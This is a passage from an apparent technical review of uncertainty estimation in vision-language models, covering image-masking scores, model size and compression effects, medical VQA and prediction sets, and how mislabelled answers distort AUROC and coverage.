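Unlike the food study, this one allowed models to decline to answer. GPT-4 Vision refused more of the blurred images than the other models did and had the lowest ECE. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, so part of this advantage comes from removing the hardest images. The models were less likely to recognise noise as damage, and sometimes took noisy photographs for pointillist paintings. In *VLM-UQBench*, by contrast, noise raised sampling scores more often than blur did on all four main models. The two studies used different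 models and corruption strengths, but a model's answers may well vary under noise even when it does not recognise the noise as damage.

The prompt also affects whether a model declines to answer. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked several VLMs to sort noisy photographs into ten categories. Under an ordinary prompt, accuracy fell as noise increased. When the prompt allowed "unknown" for ambiguous images, the models rejected more of the noisier images and were much more accurate on the rest.

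Variation between answers was a less useful sign of uncertainty on specialised images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions of an ordinary photograph varied more once noise had damaged it. Its descriptions of a galaxy hardly varied, even though human annotators disagreed about whether the galaxy had spiral arms. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the model lacked the knowledge to recognise the ambiguity. Variation may therefore reveal a damaged image more easily than one that is ambiguous only to an expert.

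### Measuring how much the image contributes

Sampled answers may vary too little when an image is ambiguous, as Huy and colleagues found. A sharp image can cause a different problem if its content contradicts the model's expectations, because the model may answer from language habit. *VAUQ* therefore measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty, by hiding the parts that received the most attention. With $H$ for the mean token entropy of the answer and $H_{\text{masked}}$ for its value after masking, the score is

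$$U = H - \alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}} - H),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the image. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1. If masking raises the first answer's entropy to 1.5, its score is −0.5. If it raises the second's only to 0.6, its score is 0.4. The second answer counts as less certain because the model would have been almost as confident without the relevant part of the image.

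The table gives AUROC for the two parts of the score on VILP, which pairs each question with images that agree with common knowledge and images that contradict it.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, expected image | LLaVA-1.5-7B, contradictory image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, expected image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contradictory image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Effect of masking alone | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
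| Both combined | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

Entropy worked well for LLaVA when the image matched expectations, but its score fell below 0.5 for both models when the image contradicted them. A likely explanation is that entropy is low when a model follows a language habit to a wrong answer, and higher when the right answer has to compete with that habit. Stated confidence, semantic entropy and Eigenscore also did much worse on the contradictory images with LLaVA. This is some of the clearest evidence that methods developed for text can fail because of what an image shows, since the questions are the same in both conditions.

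The combined score did slightly worse than masking alone on contradictory images, but the kind of image is not known in advance. Across four datasets and four models, VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 comparisons. The next table compares VAUQ with semantic entropy on VILP and on average across the other three datasets, which cover general visual questions, questions about specific regions, and basic visual perception.

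| Model | VILP, semantic entropy | VILP, VAUQ | Other sets, semantic entropy | Other sets, VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.637 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.775 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.635 | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.520 | 0.641 | 0.548 | 0.720 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.642 | 0.652 | 0.701 | 0.759 |

For the LLaVA models, VAUQ's advantage was largest on VILP, as expected from its rationale. For the other two models, it was larger on other datasets. Semantic entropy was unusually weak with Qwen2.5-VL, where perplexity, a simple token-level score, averaged 0.658 on the three datasets other than VILP. VAUQ's lead over semantic entropy on that model therefore overstates the benefit of masking. VAUQ was also faster, taking 0.73 seconds per question on LLaVA-1.5-7B compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy.

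The choice of what to mask had a modest effect. On questions where the region containing the evidence was marked, LLaVA-1.5-7B's AUROC was 0.733 with random masking, 0.752 with the whole image removed and 0.778 with the most-attended parts masked. Masking the marked region gave 0.786, so attention was a reasonable guide to where the evidence was.

Masking can show that a model ignored the image, but it is less suited to showing that the model misread it. If a model mistakes a half-hidden cup for a bowl, masking the cup may raise the entropy sharply, and VAUQ would then treat the wrong answer as well supported. The CLEVR tests in *VLM-UQBench* are consistent with this limit. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given damaged images, the median correlation between changes in score and new errors was 0.18 for VAUQ, 0.16 for the same entropy without masking and 0.19 with random masking.

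## Model size and underlying accuracy

Larger VLMs give fewer wrong answers, which alone improves several measures of uncertainty, even if errors are no easier to detect. Most scores separate wrong answers from right ones about as well on large models as on small ones. P(True) improved with size in the widest comparison but got worse in another.

### Which scores improve with size

Seifi and colleagues tested twelve models from four generations, each in three sizes. The table gives coverage at 20% risk, averaged across the four generations.

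| Size | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, kernel language entropy | AUROC, token entropy | Coverage, P(True) | Coverage, kernel language entropy | Coverage, token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 7B–8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 26B–72B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The coverage of token entropy rose from 0.25 to 0.45 while its AUROC hardly changed, which accuracy can explain. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, the threshold accepts 30 right and 10 wrong answers out of every 100, an error rate of 25%. If the model is right 70% of the time, the threshold accepts 42 right and 6 wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. The score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases, but only the second meets a 20% limit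 on errors.

The choice of model affected coverage more than the choice of method did. Average coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across models and from 0.17 to 0.46 across methods. AUROC depended more on the method, with averages ranging from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models.

P(True) improved with model size in every generation, by 0.13 from the smallest to the largest InternVL2 model but by only 0.03 for InternVL3.5. Kernel language entropy fell with size in Qwen3-VL, from 0.73 to 0.68. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.76 using one extra run, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy using ten samples.

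P(True) may work better in larger models because it comes from a question the model has to answer, and larger models answer questions better. Replies of "unknown" also became more useful in some larger models. On Qwen2-VL-72B, they gave the right decision 75.1% of the time, more often than any other method with a fixed threshold. Stated confidence figures did not improve in the same way.

Results from text-only models are partly similar. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compared reasoning models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The AUROC of stated confidence generally rose with model size, while the AUROC of semantic entropy changed less steadily. The models came from different developers, so size was not the only difference between them.

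The relationship between model size and detection can also be U-shaped. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested its own method on InternVL models with 4, 8, 26 and 38 billion parameters. Detection was strong for the smallest and largest models and weaker in between. The paper suggests that small models make obvious errors, medium-sized models make subtler ones, and large models make few. The explanation for large models is incomplete, because making fewer errors does not make each one easier to detect.

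### Eight scores on medical images

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight scores on twelve VLMs. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight kinds of medical image: MRI, CT, X-ray, endoscopy, histopathology (tissue samples), microscopy, retinal photographs and skin photographs. Each question had two to five options, and the models answered with a letter in brackets and a short text. The researchers drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.6, varying the order of the options.

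Three scores use token probabilities: the NLL of the option letter alone, and the mean and maximum NLL over the whole answer. Two measure agreement between samples, including semantic entropy with one group per option. Two measure how spread out the answers' embeddings are in a separate text encoder, and the last uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. The study includes neither self-report nor probes, so it cannot test whether P(True) improves with size.

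The option-letter score was among the best at separating right from wrong answers on 11 of the 12 models. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.675 for the next-best score. It probably did better than the other token-level scores because they also include the text after the letter, which dilutes them. It also needs no extra samples. But 0.720 was the highest AUROC in the study, and GPT-4.1-Mini had an ECE above 0.39 with every score.

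Four model families included more than one size:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, option letter | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.2% | 0.636 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.1% | 0.670 | 0.618 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.658 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 35.5% | 0.621 | 0.596 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 39.0% | 0.670 | 0.632 |
| Molmo 7B | 33.9% | 0.491 | 0.551 |
| Molmo 72B | 35.2% | 0.598 | 0.558 |
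| MedGemma 4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.508 |
| MedGemma 27B | 39.3% | 0.551 | 0.562 |

The option-letter score improved with size in three families but got worse in MedGemma, a family trained on medical data. Semantic entropy improved in all four families, though by only 0.007 for Molmo. The Qwen models are harder to compare because the 72B model gave no usable option in 7.9% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for the 7B model.

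Accuracy predicts the quality of the score better than size does. Molmo 72B had a lower AUROC on the option letter than four of the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and was also less accurate than those four. Across all twelve models, the correlation between accuracy and this AUROC is about 0.78.

The calibration results are less clear. Fazla and colleagues report that ECE improved with size for Molmo and MedGemma but worsened for Qwen, from 0.125 to 0.197. However, the 0.125 comes from the older Qwen2-VL 7B. Within Qwen2.5-VL, the best ECE rose only from 0.169 to 0.197. The researchers also turned scores into confidences by rescaling each one to between 0 and 1, so part of the ECE reflects this rescaling.

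### Why scores get worse where accuracy is low

The same pattern appears across image types, with the uncertainty scores least useful where Qwen2.5-VL-72B made the most errors. The model answered 69.3% of the MRI questions correctly, and the uncertainty scores performed best there. Its accuracy was 34.2% on endoscopy and 32.3% on histopathology. On both, the option-letter score had an AUROC of about 0.60, every other score had a lower AUROC, and ECE was around 0.40.

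In 74 of the 96 combinations of model and score, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 across the eight kinds of image. But each correlation was calculated from only eight points, and some were negative, such as −0.495 for Molmo 7B with the option-letter score.

Lucky guesses may explain part of this. Suppose a model knows some answers, guesses the rest at random from four options, and has a score that perfectly identifies its guesses. If it knows 60% of the answers, it guesses another 10% correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. Known answers always get a lower uncertainty score than wrong ones, while lucky guesses tie with them, which gives an AUROC of

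$$\frac{0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.10}{0.70} \approx 0.93.$$

If the model can answer only 10% of the questions without guessing, its accuracy is 32.5% and most of its correct answers are lucky guesses. AUROC drops to about 0.65, even though the score still identifies every guess. A lower AUROC on hard multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the score is worse at identifying guesses.

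When a model has to click on a screen, by contrast, a random click almost never lands on the right button. In Kumar and colleagues' ARGUS results, the best token-level score did better on difficult professional software than on the easiest screenshots for all four open models. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the AUROC was 0.873 on the professional software, where accuracy was 27.4%, and 0.741 on the easiest set, where accuracy was 88.3%. The screenshots differ in other ways too, but a score can still work well when accuracy is low.

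### Removing the right answer

Fazla and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty rises when a question becomes harder. In one version, they added "None of the options is correct" as an option and kept the right one, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the other, they replaced the right option with this statement, making it the right answer, and accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points.

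The next table shows the effect of removing the right option. Changes in uncertainty are in points on a 0–100 scale, and disagreement is the share of sampled answers that differ from the most common one.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in option-letter uncertainty | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.1% | 17.6% | +1.9 | +1.3 |
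| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | +11.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | +0.4 |

Uncertainty hardly rose when the right option was removed, except for disagreement on the 72B model. That rise is doubtful evidence that the model detected the missing answer, because its disagreement rose more, by 18.3 points, when the right option stayed alongside the new one. The contrast was larger for GPT-4.1-Mini, where disagreement rose 22.1 points when the right option stayed and 0.4 points when it was removed.

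Larger Qwen2.5-VL models were better at choosing the "none" option, but size did not help in every family. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy after the change was 16.2% at 7B and 13.0% at 34B. Some models may also tend to avoid "none" regardless of the question, so the test partly measures that tendency.

Uncertainty on the original question was more informative. Among questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B first got right, the option-letter score predicted which answers would become wrong with an AUROC of 0.798 when the researchers added the "none" option and 0.648 when they removed the correct option. A high score can therefore indicate that an answer is more likely to become wrong if the options change, even though the score does not rise once the answer is wrong.

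### Prediction sets and accuracy

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, concluded that larger models are consistently better at quantifying uncertainty. They tested 18 VLMs on six datasets of multiple-choice questions about images, covering science, mathematics, medicine and general university subjects. Their main measure was the size of prediction sets.

A prediction set is a shortlist of options built to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. The method, called conformal prediction, first looks at the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right option on $n$ labelled questions. In the simplest version, it sorts the values of $1-p$ and takes the one at rank $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ as a threshold $\hat{q}$. The shortlist for a new question is

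$$C = \{y : p(y) \geq 1-\hat{q}\}.$$

If $1-\hat{q}$ is 0.08 and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first three. The 90% guarantee holds on average over questions like the labelled ones, not for each question separately.

Smaller sets are more useful, but they do not necessarily mean that a model's confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time can meet the 90% target with one option per question, even if its confidence is always the same and its AUROC is therefore 0.5. Another model might be right 60% of the time and have an AUROC of 1, because its confidence is always higher when it is right, but give no indication of which of the other three options is correct when it is wrong. It can give one option for the 60% of questions it gets right, but for the rest it must list its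 first choice and an average of 2.25 others to reach 90% overall. Its sets therefore average 1.9 options.

The results for families with more than one size show how closely set size follows accuracy:

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 41.9%, 49.9%, 54.3% | 4.4, 4.0, 3.7 |
| InternVL3 | 1B, 2B, 8B | 40.0%, 51.1%, 56.8% | 4.2, 3.6, 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B, 72B | 43.0%, 55.5% | 4.0, 3.6 |
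| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B, 13B | 32.4%, 35.8% | 4.7, 4.6 |

In every family, the larger model was more accurate and had smaller sets. Model size predicts set size poorly across families. InternVL3 2B had the same average set size as Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and InternVL3 8B had smaller sets than the 72B model at similar accuracy. Across the 16 models with available token probabilities, the correlation between accuracy and set size is about −0.96. These results show that larger models in a family can narrow down the answer further, but they provide little evidence about whether those models are better at recognising their errors.

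Azad and colleagues also treat lower entropy as better uncertainty quantification. By that standard, a model that always puts all its probability on one option would be perfect, however often it was wrong. Gemma 3 27B had lower average entropy than InternVL3 8B (0.071 versus 0.612), but InternVL3 8B was more accurate and had smaller sets.

### A larger model that was also compressed

ARGUS includes a case in which most scores got worse as the model grew. When Qwen2.5-VL went from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the sampling methods lost an average of 0.277 AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of screenshots of professional software. The table shows the change for individual scores on all four screenshot sets.

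| Change from 7B to 72B | ScreenSpot-V2 (easiest) | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points) | +4.4 | +17.3 | +19.4 | +13.0 |
| Semantic entropy | +0.042 | −0.295 | +0.010 | −0.007 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.118 | −0.096 | −0.071 | −0.119 |
| P(True) | −0.117 | −0.298 | −0.045 | −0.033 |
| Stated confidence | +0.066 | +0.067 | +0.011 | +0.026 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | −0.053 | +0.007 | +0.043 | +0.028 |

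The large loss for semantic entropy occurred on only one dataset, where all six sampling scores performed at chance. These scores measure disagreement in different ways, so the samples themselves probably contained almost no information about errors, perhaps because of a problem with that run. The loss is therefore weak evidence that model size has a general effect.

The fall in P(True) is harder to dismiss because it occurred on all four datasets. It contradicts the trend that Seifi and colleagues found, which also held for Qwen models. Judging a pair of coordinates may be a different skill from judging an answer in words. Stated confidence moved in the opposite direction to P(True), so even the two self-report methods do not show a common effect of size.

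Compression is another possible cause. Kumar and colleagues call this the "scale only" comparison, but their 72B model was a compressed version that stores its weights with less precision. Ferdous separated the two changes in tests of Qwen2-VL on the damaged and undamaged food photographs:

| Qwen2-VL version | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
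| 2B, compressed to 4 bits | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Compressing the 2B model lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but lowered the AUROC of token probability by 0.15. That AUROC was 0.18 higher for the compressed 7B model than for the compressed 2B model. An effect of compression could therefore easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. But each condition had an average of only 6 to 11 errors. The averages also leave out conditions with too few errors, so the three rows may not cover the same conditions. Ferdous did not test any model larger than 2B at full precision, so the loss from compression at 72B could be quite different.

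Other studies find that the effect of compression varies. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), compression sometimes improved calibration, depending on the pretraining data. Compressing the part of the model that handles text raised calibration error by 98% and was much riskier than compressing the part that handles images. For text-only models, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit compression usually lowered average confidence only slightly, but by as much as 13% for one model on one dataset.

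### What each measure can say about size

AUROC is the most direct measure of whether larger models' uncertainty scores are better at separating wrong answers from right ones, because it does not depend on the error rate. However, it can fall if a larger model mainly fixes the errors that were easy to detect, as can also happen with a better vision encoder.

Larger models also make new errors. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave 29,386 questions to 19 VLMs from four families and looked for types of question on which larger models did worse. Within those types, they found 4,342 questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one from the same family got wrong. None of the uncertainty studies appears to account for this by comparing smaller and larger models on the questions that both get wrong.

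Coverage measures how much work a system could take on with a larger model, whether the improvement comes from higher accuracy or better uncertainty scores. Dividing coverage by its ceiling, $a/(1-r)$ for accuracy $a$ and risk limit $r$, does not remove the effect of accuracy. At a 20% risk limit on a large test, random scores give almost no coverage if the model is right 70% of the time, but full coverage if it is right 80% of the time.

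ECE is the least informative of the three about how well a model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers. In the food study, the full-precision 2B model's stated confidence had a better ECE than its token probabilities (0.011 versus 0.053) but was much worse at finding errors.

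## Correctness labels for free-form visual answers

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer or a click exactly, but grading a free-form answer requires judging its meaning, and some of the resulting correctness labels are wrong. Random label errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5. If the errors and the uncertainty score both depend on the same factor, such as answer length, the errors can change which method ranks first.

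### Marking one answer several ways

A photograph shows a puppy, the reference answer is "puppy", and a model answers "a small brown dog". The label depends on the marking method:

| Label type | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| String match | Whether the reference appears in the answer | Wrong |
| Several annotators | The answer and those of ten people | Wrong, even if three people wrote "dog" |
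| Text similarity, by words (ROUGE-L) | The longest sequence of words the two texts share | Wrong, with a score of 0 |
| Text similarity, by vectors | The two texts' vectors from a text encoder | Depends on the threshold |
| Language model as judge | The meaning of the answer and the reference, given the question | Probably right |

String matching also fails when numbers are written differently, not only on synonyms. On clean counting questions in *VLM-UQBench*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy would be 12.7% if every answer containing the reference string counted as correct. It is 98.7% with a scorer that converts number words to digits and matches whole words.

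VQAv2 and VizWiz have answers from ten people for each question, and the usual rule gives full credit to an answer that at least three of them gave. This rule suits models that answer in one or two words. If three people wrote "dog", a model that answers "dog" gets full credit, but one that answers "a small brown dog" gets none if nobody wrote that phrase.

ROUGE-L is usually reported as an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The answer "A small brown puppy" contains the whole one-word reference, but only one of its four words matches, so its F1 is 0.4. It counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3 and incorrect at 0.5.

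Vector similarity handles synonyms better but can miss a changed fact. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took correct answers from a text model and changed only the key fact. The original and altered answers had an average similarity of 0.91, so "a small brown cat" might also be marked correct. Entailment models, which many sampling methods use to group answers, erred the other way, giving a correct full sentence and the bare reference answer an average similarity of only 0.27.

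A language model acting as judge can recognise that "a small brown dog" may match the reference answer "a puppy". But if it is given only the question, the reference and the answer, it cannot check whether the dog is brown. A lenient judge would accept the colour even if the VLM invented it, and a strict one might reject it even if it is correct. Invented details are often perceptual errors, so a lenient judge without the image can miss some of the errors that matter most in a VLM.

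A long answer may be labeled incorrect because of one wrong clause. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Seifi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for long answers do not distinguish invented content from omissions, partly correct responses or overcautious replies that give no answer.

### What random errors do to AUROC

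Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong, and 10% of the labels in each group are flipped at random. Then 42 answers are labelled wrong, and 36 of them are actually wrong, a share of $P_w = 36/42 \approx 0.86$. The other 58 are labelled right, and 54 of them are actually right, a share of $P_r = 54/58 \approx 0.93$.

AUROC compares one answer labelled wrong with one labelled right. If both labels are correct, the score ranks the pair properly with probability $A$, the true AUROC. If both are incorrect, the chance is $1-A$. If only one is incorrect, the two answers are really of the same kind, and the chance is one half. Adding up the cases gives

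$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(P_w + P_r - 1).$$

If the true AUROC is 0.80, the measured AUROC is $0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.79 \approx 0.74$. Even a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.89.

A loss of 0.06 is as large as many gaps between methods. In the averages Seifi and colleagues report, kernel language entropy leads semantic entropy by 0.03 and token entropy by 0.07. Purely random errors do not favour any method, since they shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion, but they make AUROCs harder to compare across datasets. If 2% of the labels were wrong on a text dataset and 10% on an image dataset, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 on both would have a measured AUROC of about 0.79 on text and 0.74 on images, which would look like a failure of transfer.

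*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, $A(1-2p)+p$ for an error rate $p$, which also comes to 0.74 here. It is exact when half of the answers are wrong, but understates the loss when few are wrong. The next table uses the fuller formula and a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Share of answers that are wrong | 2.5% of labels flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
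|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The loss is greater for an accurate model because it makes few real errors, so right answers that the judge mismarked make up a larger share of the answers labeled "wrong". Evaluating such a model therefore requires more accurate labels.

Wrong labels can reduce measured coverage even more. A model with 60% accuracy and an uncertainty score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones has 63% coverage at a 5% risk limit. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a tenth of its right answers are marked wrong, which exceeds the limit, so on a large test the model would appear to have no coverage.

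Random errors in correctness labels can also change how methods rank on a finite test. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) added simulated noise to the correctness scores and found that the ranking of confidence measures became less stable as the noise increased. The same judge model can also grade the same answer differently. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, and that using four judges roughly halved it.

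### When the score and the label both depend on length

Label errors can be correlated with uncertainty scores when both depend on answer length. Suppose "puppy" and "a small brown puppy asleep on the sofa" both correctly describe a photograph, and the reference answer is "puppy". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, the first answer has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.43, so a score based on the probability of the whole answer treats the longer one as less certain. ROUGE-L gives the longer answer an F1 of 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 marks it wrong. The uncertainty score then appears to have detected an error, although both answers are correct and the model gave every word the same probability.

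*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of shared bias distorts AUROC. A method's AUROC comes out too high if its confident answers are more likely to be wrongly labeled "right", and too low if they are less likely to be. Unlike random errors, this bias can change how methods rank however large the test is.

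They then measured the effect on text, with eight uncertainty methods, seven ways of labelling answers, four models and four sets of factual questions. The ranking of methods changed with the labels. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as real uncertainty methods when the labels came from word overlap or vector similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

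Four people marked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The labels that agreed best with their marks came from Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to act as judge, and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency. A version of ROUGE-L came next. It checks only whether the answer contains all of the reference's words, so it does not penalise length. Most other word-overlap and vector measures agreed poorly with the human marks and depended heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as correct. Earlier studies had used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and the best one varied between datasets.

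Answer length can remain informative even when a judge labels correctness. Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results over several judges and found that length, treated as an uncertainty method, ranked among the three best in 31% of their comparisons, compared with 25% for P(True). Longer answers may be wrong more often on some questions, so length can be a real sign of error as well as a source of bias, and an uncertainty method should have to outperform it.

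Researchers can also make a favoured method look better by choosing the label type that suits it. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the best label type for each method, perplexity's share of top-three places rose from 12.5% to 44.4%.

A judge and an uncertainty score can share other biases. Santilli and colleagues suggest that a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence might both depend on writing style. They also warn against using the same language model to judge correctness and compute the uncertainty score. Seifi and colleagues avoided this by using a commercial model for the labels and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B to compare sampled answers. Trained probes add a further risk because they can learn the judge's mistakes from their training labels, and repeating those mistakes then improves their test results.

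### Length and refusals in VLM-UQBench

Answer length is a similar confound in *VLM-UQBench*, even though its main labels mark poor photographs and questions instead of wrong answers. In detecting poor photographs, the number of words in Gemma 4 12B's answer had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Across the eight models with stored answers and the three kinds of flawed input, length outperformed semantic entropy in 8 of 24 cases.

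Refusals explain much of this. When a photograph is too blurred to read, a model may reply with a sentence about the blur instead of a short answer. The researchers controlled for answer length in two ways, by comparing only answers of identical length and by removing the length trend found in answers to clean inputs, and kept the lower result. The table shows results for poor photographs.

| Model | Refusals, poor / clean | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best sampling score after length control |
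|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% / 3% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% / 3% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% / 1% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% / 2% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 19% / 2% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% / 1% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Sampling scores kept most of their value on models that rarely refused. For Gemma and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding a sampling score to a length-only classifier changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01. The scores were better at detecting poor questions, where the best one stayed above 0.60 on all nine models after the control.

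These corrected figures are uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.51 comes from answers cut to 20 tokens, and it rises to 0.66 when the control uses the full answer length. Most answers from open models such as Mistral and InternVL reached the 20-token limit, so there was little variation in length to control for.

Refusals are a way of expressing uncertainty, so it is also debatable whether they should count as a confound. But a system can recognise a refusal from the text of one answer, so the extra samples are wasted if a sampling score does little more than detect refusals.

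Refusals cause a different problem when the labels mark wrong answers, because studies differ on whether to count them as errors. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 60 are right, 30 are wrong and 10 are refusals. A score that only recognised refusals would have an AUROC of 0.625 if refusals counted as errors and 0.5 if they were excluded. Seifi and colleagues use labels that can count overcautious non-answers as errors, while *VLM-UQBench* excludes abstentions when it tests whether scores detect new errors on altered images.

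### When people disagree or the reference is wrong

People often describe the same photograph at different levels of detail, such as "dog" and "spaniel". Even in the clean set of *VLM-UQBench*, at least three of five crowd workers gave differences in detail as a reason for disagreement on two-thirds of the questions. A model scored against a single reference answer can therefore lose credit for choosing a different but acceptable level of detail.

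In the benchmark, uncertainty scores did not rise on a separate set of VizWiz questions where people's answers differed only in wording, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.51. If the correctness label penalises unexpected phrasing, a correct answer may therefore look like a confident error.

Sometimes the reference is simply wrong. POPE, the set of object questions in the BICR tests, takes its yes-or-no answers from existing image annotations. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check all 500 of its images:

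| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people standing behind glass. Some cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Correcting the reference answers and removing ambiguous questions changed the ranking of models. By F1 score, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Ovis2-4B's apparent errors fell from 292 in 3,000 questions to 140 in about 2,730, so roughly half came from wrong reference answers or ambiguous questions.

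Neuhaus and Hein did not test uncertainty scores, but labelling errors probably have a large effect on their measured performance. If half of the answers labelled wrong were actually right, and the score treated them like any other right answers, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as about $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.70$. Coverage would also fall, because many of the answers labelled wrong would have low uncertainty.

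Selecting hard images can make label errors more common, because a correct answer looks like a failure when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image-classification benchmarks built from images that models appeared to get wrong. For the best of 103 models, 51% of the errors were on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that label errors were 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as in ImageNet itself.

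Questions about computer-generated scenes can also be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. *VLM-UQBench* started with 600 questions about CLEVR scenes, and a check against the scene descriptions flagged 138 of them. Most either referred to an object that was not unique or had more than one correct answer, and 21 had answers that contradicted the scene. The researchers removed all 138.

### One answer labelled, several scored

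The correctness label usually applies to a single answer, generated at a temperature of zero or close to it, while sampling scores are computed from a different set of answers. If five of ten samples are "puppy" and the other five are "kitten", semantic entropy is 0.69 whichever answer the user receives, but one would be labelled correct and the other incorrect.

P(True) scores the answer the user gets, so it can in principle distinguish the two cases. A sampling method can also do this by counting how many samples agree with that answer, as Kumar and colleagues did for clicks. Comparisons between semantic entropy and P(True) therefore mix whether the question is difficult for the model with whether this particular answer is wrong.

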